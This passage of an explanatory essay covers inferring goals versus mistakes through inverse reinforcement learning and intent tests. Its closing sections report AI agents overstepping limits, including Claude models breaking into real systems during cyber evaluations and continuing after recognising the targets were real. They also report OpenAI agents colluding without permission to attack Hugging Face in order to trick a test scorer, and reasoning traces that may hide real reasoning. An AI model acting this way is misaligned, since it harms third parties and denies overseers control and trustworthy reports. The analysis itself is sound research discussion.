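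In the sequel, *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) add an environment that changes with the players' actions. Any defection in a rich environment makes it poor, and they compare three rules for its recovery. Bayesian tit-for-tat resisted many fixed strategies and increased cooperation, although its success depended on the recovery rule and the other strategies present. Here, one accidental defection can lower the benefits of cooperation for both players, even if the partner forgives it.

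### When each allows for the other's mistakes

In the models so far, a player reacts to what its partner has already done. Game theorists also study players who choose at the same time and must anticipate each other's errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the Boltzmann rule and accounts for how often the others err when valuing its own actions.

Suppose A and B set out each morning without seeing what the other does. Both are benign but want to retaliate. For each of them, going round is worth 2 more than driving through if the other goes round, and 2 less if the other drives through. If each drives through with probability p, the equilibrium satisfies

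p = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (2 − 4p)))

| Beta | Chance of driving through if the other is sure to go round | Chance of driving through in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |

With a beta of 2, expecting accidents barely changes anything. With a beta of 1, each neighbour's accidents give the other a reason to retaliate, and retaliation prompts more retaliation until both drive through half the time. An observer who knew beta but ignored this feedback would expect benign neighbours to drive through on only 12% of days, and so would probably call these two hostile.

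Knowing beta isn't always enough either. With a beta of 2, the same two neighbours have another stable equilibrium, in which they drive through each other's crops on 98% of days. An observer would need to know whether they are in a feud before inferring what either of them wants.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses a related equilibrium to infer the rewards of several agents at once. In this equilibrium, each agent's action follows the Boltzmann rule given what the others do. With a beta of 1, a benign B that wants to retaliate drives through on 12% of the days when A goes round and on 88% of the days when A drives through. A hostile B that gains 2 from the damage drives through on 88% of days whatever A does.

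B's drive through A's crop is therefore evidence of hostility only on a day when A went round B's crop, when it raises the probability of hostility from 5% to 28%. On a day when A drove through B's crop, the probability stays at 5%. This distinguishes retaliation from hostility without modelling beliefs about beliefs, but it works only if B knows what A did. If B retaliates for damage that someone else caused, the only explanations available in the model are noise and a wish to harm A.

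## Can mistakes be told apart from different goals by behaviour alone?

Suppose A knows B's whole policy, meaning what B would do at every fork, in any vehicle and any weather. Watching B any longer would teach A nothing new. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that A still couldn't work out what B wants without assuming something about B's goals or how B makes mistakes.

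### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is the whole process, biases included, that turns the reward function into a policy:

planner(reward function) = policy

A knows the right-hand side and wants to recover both parts of the left. The first theorem has two halves:

1. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.
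2. For any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy.

The first half of the proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy in question. The second half follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy.

If A is determined to think well of B, there is therefore a planner that turns goodwill into a flattened crop every morning. If A is determined to think that B never errs, there is a reward function that explains the same mornings. In Bayes' rule, the problem lies in the likelihood:

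P(policy | reward function) = sum over planners of P(policy | reward function, planner) × P(planner)

A needs a probability for each planner to compute a likelihood and update. Assuming Boltzmann noise with a particular beta provides these probabilities by giving one planner a probability of 1.

IRL's other ambiguities are milder. Some don't affect which plan is best, and watching the agent elsewhere can resolve others, just as a turning on the right exposes B's blind spot on the left. But the ambiguity between planner and goal can remain wherever A watches.

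### The neighbour who gets everything backwards

If a planner and a reward function together fit B's behaviour, so do their negatives. The negative of a planner does for any goal what the original would do for the opposite goal. So if B wants to flatten the crop and is competent, it behaves exactly as it would if it wanted the crop to survive but reliably did the opposite of what would help.

In the Boltzmann model, a B with a negative beta tends to choose the option it values less. A hostile B that gains 2 from the damage and has a beta of 1 drives through on 88% of days. A benign B that loses 2 from the damage and has a beta of −1 drives through equally often, because beta × Q stays the same when both beta and Q change sign.

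Suppose A's prior probability of hostility is 5%, and A thinks that some share of neighbours choose backwards, whatever their goals.

| Share of neighbours who choose backwards | Hostile, after one drive through | Hostile, after ten drives through |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 98% |
| 1% | 27% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |

More drives would hardly change the last column, except in the top row, where the probability keeps approaching 100%. In the bottom row, A learns nothing from any amount of damage. A can avoid this without a strong assumption, since believing that 99 neighbours in 100 roughly do what serves them is enough to reach 84%. But A can't learn that proportion by watching B at the fork.

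The exact mirror image of a hostile B would also want to stay away from the gate and waste fuel, yet it drives efficiently to the gate every morning. A could reasonably dismiss this explanation as implausible.

Opposite goals can also lead to the same act when the agent pursues each of them sensibly. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. Likewise, a hostile B and a kind B who thinks A wants the field cleared would both drive through the crop.

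In practice, an observer would watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that anyone who interprets those other hands is already making many assumptions about how people think.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

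Their argument starts from the fact that a planner and reward function that fit B's behaviour can't be much simpler than B's policy. This is because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.

They then construct three pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy, and call them degenerate because each fits the policy perfectly without explaining it.

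| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the reward function and outputs the policy | zero for everything | B wants nothing and just drives this way |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | B wants to do exactly what it does |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | B hates everything it does and always chooses the worst |

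None of these explanations allows for an accident. In the first two rows B never makes a mistake, and in the last row everything B does is a mistake. All three are close to the simplest explanations possible, so a simplicity prior favours them over any explanation in which B wants something and sometimes fails to get it.

This last step requires sensible explanations to be more complex, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to include the size of that effect for each product and each person.

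Their other reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When researchers asked people which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, the answers varied, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. So if A divides B's behaviour into aims and errors, the result will contain information about A's culture and history that is not in B's policy.

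Even if A excludes the three degenerate pairs, A can't use simplicity to tell whether B is benign or hostile, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs.

### What could acting on the wrong goal cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how large the regret could be for an observer who wants to act on the other agent's behalf. They apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

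Suppose A wants to do B a favour and can either protect the crop or flatten it. B's reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. Protecting the crop leads to that regret if B hates the crop as much as possible, and flattening it does if B loves it as much as possible. If A tosses a coin to decide, the expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and A can't guarantee anything better.

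The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that large regret is likely. It also matters less to A, who can fence off the crop, than to someone trying to serve B.

### How much does the argument assume?

One weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of B is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claims to languages in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or adding a minus sign, have short programs. A would already have to know the right explanation to design a language that favours it.

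However, even a small difference in length can matter. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some modest constant. If choosing backwards takes 10 bits more to describe than choosing well, a prior that halves with each bit makes it about 1,000 times less probable, which is roughly the 0.1% row of the table, where A reaches 98%. A simplicity prior could therefore settle A's question in a language that describes competence slightly more briefly than perversity. But nothing in B's behaviour gives A a reason to use that language, and using it would not remove the three degenerate pairs.

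Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because they can run nearly as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect others to meet that requirement.

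A more practical objection is that the theorem allows implausible planners, including processes that ignore what an agent wants and so hardly count as planners. If A considers only Boltzmann planners with a positive beta, that rules out both the backwards neighbour and the degenerate pairs. Most IRL research does something like this. The restriction may be a good one, but Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about B's goals or rationality that A can't derive from B's behaviour alone.

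People do seem to manage this, since they judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. The presumption of good intentions in the trolley experiments looks like one of them. Shared assumptions make everyday judgments possible, but they don't show that those judgments are correct. If everyone in A's village assumes that nobody could miss that turning, they will all agree that B is hostile, even if B has a blind spot.

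### The easy problem that stays hard

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a less formal argument to the same effect in 2015. He described an "easy goal inference problem", in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would even include B's reply if A asked about the crop. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on this problem.

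Christiano thought the usual test of a model, how well it predicts, doesn't help separate mistakes from goals. A perfect model of B predicts everything B does, including the mistakes, without identifying which actions are mistakes. Christiano was interested in AI systems that would make better decisions than the people they learn from. Such a system needs a model of human error to determine which parts of people's behaviour to copy and which to discard, so he considered that model "the main affair". A is in a similar position, because A could forecast perfectly when B will flatten the crop and still not know whether to blame B.

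Christiano also doubted that there is a principled way to define what an error-free person would do. He thought that if researchers asked what the human brain is optimising, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. He expected a full description of human error to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour.

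This is Christiano's judgment, not a proof, and he made an exception for narrow domains. When someone drives from one place to another, they act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. B's trip to the gate is a narrow domain, so Boltzmann noise may describe B's driving well, but whether B bears A a grudge is a much broader question.

### How wrong can the model be?

Most observers make assumptions about the planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that nobody will realistically build a model of human behaviour without errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model leads the observer to infer a mostly accurate goal, but it may not be if a slight error in the model can make the inferred goal completely wrong.

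Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who assumes one behavioural model while the agent follows another. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward function agrees with the true one, which can mean that both rank all possible policies in the same order or, less strictly, that both have the same best policies.

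| What the observer assumes | What the agent really does | What the observer is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Boltzmann noise with a different beta | the order of all policies |
| Boltzmann noise | takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | the best policies |
| Boltzmann noise | Boltzmann noise with a different discount rate or model of the world | neither |
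| perfect rationality | anything else | neither |

Any positive beta works in the top row because a wrong beta changes only the size of the inferred rewards, not their order. The true beta may differ from one reward function to another. But the theorem assumes it is never negative, which excludes the backwards neighbour.

The second row covers epsilon-greedy agents. If a benign B drives through the crop on 5% of days because of random slips, an observer who assumes a beta of 1 will conclude that B loses 2.9 from the damage. That figure may be wrong, but the observer will still know that B prefers to go round. The row does not cover a benign B with a blind spot, because that B takes the worse route most often.

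### Why this doesn't rescue an observer with little data

The theorem about beta describes what happens with unlimited data. An observer who knows that B drives through the crop on 12% of days can see that B prefers to go round, whatever beta is. After a single drive, A doesn't know whether B does this on 12% of days or 88%, and beta determines how strongly A should favour one over the other. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier examples, in which one drive through the crop made hostility 13% likely with a beta of 0.5 and 99% likely with a beta of 4.

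Even with unlimited data, learning how B ranks policies isn't always enough to judge its intent. In the version of the field where driving through damages B's tyres, driving through leaves a benign B 5 worse off and a hostile B 1 worse off. A hostile B with a beta of 0.5 and a benign B with a beta of 0.1 both drive through on 38% of days. If A doesn't know beta, it can't tell them apart however long it watches this fork. The theorem still holds because both prefer to go round, so they rank the two routes in the same order even though they feel differently about the crop.

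### Errors about time and about the world

The discount rate is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after one step of delay, so at a rate of 0.9 it keeps 90%. Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorem shows that an observer who has this rate wrong can't be sure of finding even the best policies. The theorem requires that the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next. It also requires that the observer's model of the agent predict the same behaviour from two reward functions if they differ only in when rewards arrive, in a way that leaves the relative values of all plans unchanged. Boltzmann rationality and perfect rationality both meet this second condition.

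At that point, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results. A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

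Suppose it takes B one step to enter the crop and another to leave it. B is benign, has a discount rate of 0.8, and goes around the crop. A assumes B's discount rate is 0.9 and considers two reward functions that B might have.

| Reward for entering the crop | Reward for leaving it | Value of driving through, at 0.9 | Value of driving through, at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 88 | −100 | −2 | 8 |

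At the rate A assumes, both reward functions predict the same behaviour, so A could settle on either. But at B's real rate, someone with the reward function in the second row would drive through. If B's rate were 0.89, A could make the same mistake with rewards of 898 and −1,000.

Few neighbours would like entering a field and dislike leaving it this strongly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the counterexamples. The problem in this example disappears if A knows that B's reward depends only on whether it enters the crop. This is another assumption about B's goals, though a mild one.

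A similar result holds for the transition function, the rule by which actions lead to new states. If the assumed model depends only on the average reward of each action, as nearly all sensible models do, an error about the result of a single action in a single state is enough to remove the guarantee.

A milder example shows how this affects judgments of harm. Suppose a lane along the edge of the crop saves B effort worth 1. B thinks there is a 10% chance of skidding into the crop and would lose 2 if that happened, so taking the lane is worth 0.8 to B. The true chance is 50%, and A assumes B knows this. If A has watched long enough to learn that the lane is worth 0.8 to B, A will conclude that B would lose only 0.4 from the damage. In fact B cares five times as much about the crop as A thinks, but underestimates the chance of skidding.

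### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It describes the reward function by a set of numbers and measures the observer's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true numbers. It measures the error in the behavioural model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

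Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, any set of observations and any assumed model of the agent have a true model that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. This holds even if every observed action is the one the agent was most likely to take. They construct the true model by changing the agent's probabilities at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, and they consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

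Their positive result limits the expected error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in the reward. The bound requires both the true and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave, which roughly means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again. Many natural biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

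Suppose B gains or loses up to 2 from the damage. With a beta of about 1, c is about 0.1, so the squared error is at most about 20 times the model's error. Suppose also that A's model has a benign B driving through on 12% of days, when the true figure is 15%. The bound implies that A's estimate of B's loss should be within about 0.3 of the truth. With unlimited data, A would estimate a loss of 1.73 instead of 2. If B could gain or lose up to 6, the factor of 20 would rise to about 800, because neighbours who care a lot about the crop all behave nearly alike.

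Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game, and used data from real people. When their conditions were likely to hold, small errors in the model of human behaviour did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

But the bound doesn't help A after one drive, because it assumes that the true reward function fits the observations better than any other under the true model. If a benign B slips into the crop once, a hostile goal fits that observation better, even if A's model of B is perfect.

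Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward function is rarely unique and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. They also reject Hong and colleagues' measure of error, which would count two neighbours' goals as almost the same if one gained 0.001 from the damage and the other lost 0.001. Skalse and Abate would give these goals the maximum distance of 1, because the goals rank the two routes in opposite orders.

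The choice of measure matters because such goals produce nearly identical behaviour. With a beta of 1, the two neighbours drive through on 50.025% and 49.975% of days, and A would need about 16 million days to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for continuous behavioural models, in which a small change in the reward leads to a small change in behaviour. Under any such model, including Boltzmann rationality, a slight error in the observed policy could reverse the inferred goal. This applies to every real observer, because a policy estimated from a limited number of observations will be slightly wrong.

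The smaller measure seems more sensible for A in this case. A neighbour who gains 0.001 from the damage is barely hostile, and A loses almost nothing by treating the two alike. Skalse and Abate agree that such tiny rewards aren't very worrying, but show that requiring a minimum size for the reward function doesn't solve the problem. B's reward function can be large because B gets a large reward on either route, and still give B almost no reason to prefer one.

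### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how people plan instead of choosing a model of their biases in advance. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes mistakes are random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can do worse. One who thinks the student overvalues short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

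Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so that an observer can't explain each action by a different way of planning. This is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different tasks. It also isn't enough, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want could do so in every environment. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

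Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When they knew the person's goals in some tasks, they first trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks. When they knew none of the goals, they learned the planner and the rewards together while pushing the planner towards optimal behaviour.

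Shah and colleagues tested this in simple navigation tasks with simulated people. Some gave in to nearby temptations or took long detours to avoid them, some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated good planning, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even when the network could learn from tasks with known goals. They concluded that observers would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

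Better networks could reduce the loss of accuracy that Shah and colleagues found, but an observer would still need to assume that people are mostly competent, or to know some of their goals from another source. Even if A trained a perfect network on B's driving alone, a hostile B would fit the data as well as a benign B that gets everything backwards.

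## What evidence beyond observed behaviour can separate mistakes from goals?

Besides watching B, A can tell B that the crop is still standing, move the fork, ask B for an explanation or, if B is a machine, inspect the program that drives it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because a complete policy already includes how B would react to each of these things. But if A is willing to assume that B mostly does what serves its goals, given what it believes, A can use such evidence to rule out particular mistakes.

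### Correcting the belief

In the poison example, the observer couldn't tell whether the person who poured the powder had misread the label. The observer could secretly swap the powder for real sugar, tell the person it is poison, and see whether they pour again. A kind person who has been told about the poison pours 5% of the time and a hostile one 90%, so a second pour multiplies the odds of hostility by 18.

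| What the label suggested | Hostile, after the first pour | Hostile, if they pour again | Hostile, if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | 0.9% | 14% | 0.1% |
| poison | 24% | 85% | 3% |

The test depends on the person believing the warning. If one person in ten thinks the observer is joking, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 6, and a second pour in the bottom row raises the probability of hostility to 66% instead of 85%.

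The warning is also less informative if the person treats it as a test. Suppose half of the hostile people who would have poured again realise that someone is watching and hold back. A second pour is still strong evidence of hostility, because a hostile person is nine times as likely to pour again as someone who made a mistake. But stopping now lowers the probability of hostility only from 24% to 16%.

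A correction tests only the explanation that the agent had a false belief. If B has a blind spot on the left, B will still miss the turning however often A tells B about the crop. Repeating the harm after a correction therefore does not prove malice, because mistakes can have causes other than false beliefs.

### Changing the situation

A can also change the field and see how B responds. Suppose A charges a toll on the track through the crop, equivalent for B to 1 unit of effort. Without a toll, each of the four neighbours in the next table drives through on 88% of days.

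| Neighbour | Drives through, no toll | Drives through, toll of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, gains 2 from the damage, beta of 1 | 88% | 73% |
| Hostile, gains 4 from the damage, beta of 0.5 | 88% | 82% |
| Benign, loses 2 from the damage, gets everything backwards | 88% | 95% |
| Benign, loses 2 from the damage, gets only the crop backwards | 88% | 73% |

The toll lets A distinguish a careful driver with a moderate grudge from a careless driver with a strong one, which A could not do by watching the original fork. It also lets A identify the neighbour who gets everything backwards, because that neighbour uses the track more when it costs more. But the first and last rows stay identical whatever toll A sets. To tell those two apart, A has to assume that nobody's judgment fails only about A's crop.

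The formal results also require the observer to know the planner from the start, and more environments don't supply that knowledge. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the rules by which actions change states. It shows that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as theory allows, provided the agent acts optimally in each one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents with a known form of Boltzmann noise. Two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, determine the reward function up to a constant.

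### Comparing B with the best and worst drivers

If B is a self-driving vehicle, A may be able to get its policy from the manufacturer. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare such a policy with the policies that would make the harm most and least likely. They use a model checker, a program that computes these probabilities exactly for an MDP, and define two quantities:

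scope of agency = highest possible P(harm) − lowest possible P(harm)

intention-quotient = (P(harm) under the agent's policy − lowest possible P(harm)) / scope of agency

Suppose B would hit the crop 5% of the time with the most careful driving, 95% with the most destructive, and 86% under its own policy. The scope of agency and the intention-quotient are both 0.9, so B is driving almost as if it wanted to hit the crop. On an icy day the figures might be 80%, 95% and 92%. The quotient is still high, at 0.8, but the scope is only 0.15, so A can infer little about B's intent from how it drove, because B could hardly have avoided the crop.

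For a whole trip, the researchers average the scope over every moment. They also average the quotient, giving more weight to moments when the scope was larger. If the scope is too small or the quotient is middling, they generate counterfactual scenarios, slightly altered versions of the event, and average over those as well.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The researchers required a scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict. They counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The original collision gave a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so they could not reach a verdict. For each of three driving programs, they then varied where the road was slippery and how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there.

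| Driving program | Scenarios examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100, the limit | 0.53 | 0.64 | no verdict |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intent |

In the original scenario, the three programs were almost impossible to tell apart because even a good driver might have hit the pedestrian on that road. A program that tries to avoid people would be easier to identify on a road where good driving is more likely to prevent a collision.

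This makes the method a good test for bad luck and occasional slips, but its verdicts depend on the investigator's choices. The search for new scenarios stops as soon as both averages pass their thresholds, and programs 1 and 3 only just reached the required scope. The investigator also decides which policies are fair to compare. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that hardly moves would make every normal driver look dangerous.

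A high quotient doesn't prove a hostile goal either. A benign B with a blind spot, who drives through the crop on 95% of days, would score close to 1, and so would a B who takes the shortcut and doesn't care about the damage. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a correct model of the environment and can't reveal what the agent believed, so they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intent.

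### Would B do it if the damage were certain anyway?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that can separate an aim from a side effect. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. When an agent has several reasons and none is enough alone, the observer has to find the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would change the agent's choice.

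This version of the test requires knowing what the agent wants and believes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer actually fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions give the same result if the agent finds the best policy whatever the observer changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

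They apply the behavioural version to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program instead, it still went to the far right. A spectator who saw it run past a coin somewhere else might think it had made a mistake, but guaranteeing it the coin didn't change its behaviour, so the coin wasn't its reason for going right. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the far right once the coin was close by.

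Real agents are noisier than the theorem allows. Suppose the track through the crop is a shortcut that saves B effort worth 1.5, and beta is 1. A hostile B who gains 2 from the damage drives through on 97% of days, but only 82% if hail is certain to flatten the crop anyway. An indifferent B drives through on 82% in both cases. A would have to watch B on many days with and without hail to see the difference.

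Fixing an outcome can also distort the test by changing what the agent knows. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or the explicit mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.

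A could make the same error by telling B that hail will flatten the crop tonight. If B had thought the field was empty, this news would also reveal the crop. A benign B might then start driving around the field out of politeness, and A would wrongly conclude that B had been driving through it to damage the crop.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An observer can often read a language model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Investigators relied on such traces in two 2026 cases where AI agents broke into real computer systems.

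*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. In six runs, models doing hacking exercises had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted on a false belief and that none had pursued a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models were trying to do.

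The evidence that the models acted on a false belief was that they kept working on the assigned exercise and their traces mostly treated the real systems as part of it. But the models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. An internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its attack would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the research model behaved as expected if a false belief were the whole explanation.

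A month later, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two likely alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation, and recklessness, a willingness to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet settled whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that they were not in a simulation. It planned to rerun the models with targeted changes to the situation and to examine their internal states directly.

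In September, Anthropic published what amounts to a belief-correction test. Researchers edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This counts against the idea that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known it was not in a simulation. The evidence is weaker than the second pour in the poison example because the model only partly believed the correction. Its estimate of the risk rose only slightly, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

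Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a secondhand summary on a company website, gives the figures. The copies judged that the evidence came from real systems in 79% of cases. During the incident, the model had recognised this in 1% of its actions, attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%.

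Sound reasoning could explain some of that gap. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each piece of evidence was four times as likely if the systems were real. One piece would raise the probability that they were real to only 4%, but four independent pieces would raise it to 72%. The model took about 300 actions, so the instructions can justify its conclusion only if it had reason to think that all the evidence came from one very realistic simulation. Such exercises often include realistic details.

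Even the harsher diagnosis, recklessness, doesn't imply that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone. A reckless B suspects that the crop is still growing but takes the shortcut through it without checking.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

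METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Stealing the answers seemed less important to them. Errors in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and those agents were already confident of this, so legitimate solutions would have been of little use to them. The attack also grew out of earlier joint projects to deceive the scorer.

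Here too, the agents acted partly on a false belief. They thought the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but METR understood that OpenAI had not implemented that check. Telling the agents this might have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they would still have been willing to cheat. They were mistaken about how to reach their goal, much as B might flatten A's crop while looking for a gate that isn't there.

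METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help one another. Their participation was therefore not an accident, although the harm to Hugging Face still looks like a side effect of what they wanted.

### How far to trust a trace

A reasoning trace helps separate two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose A puts the probability that B is hostile at 28% after one drive, and B then says it thought the crop was gone. If a benign B would say this 90% of the time and a hostile B 60% of the time, the excuse lowers the probability only to 21%. An admission can be stronger evidence. If a benign B would admit to knowing about the crop 1% of the time and a hostile B 10% of the time, an admission raises the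 probability from 28% to 80%. By the same reasoning, the OpenAI agents' acknowledgment that they were out of scope deserves more weight than Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

Training can make a model's reasoning traces weaker evidence of whether it made a mistake or pursued a goal. Anthropic tries not to train its models on these traces, because doing so could teach them to hide their real reasoning, but it found that some training runs had included the traces by accident.

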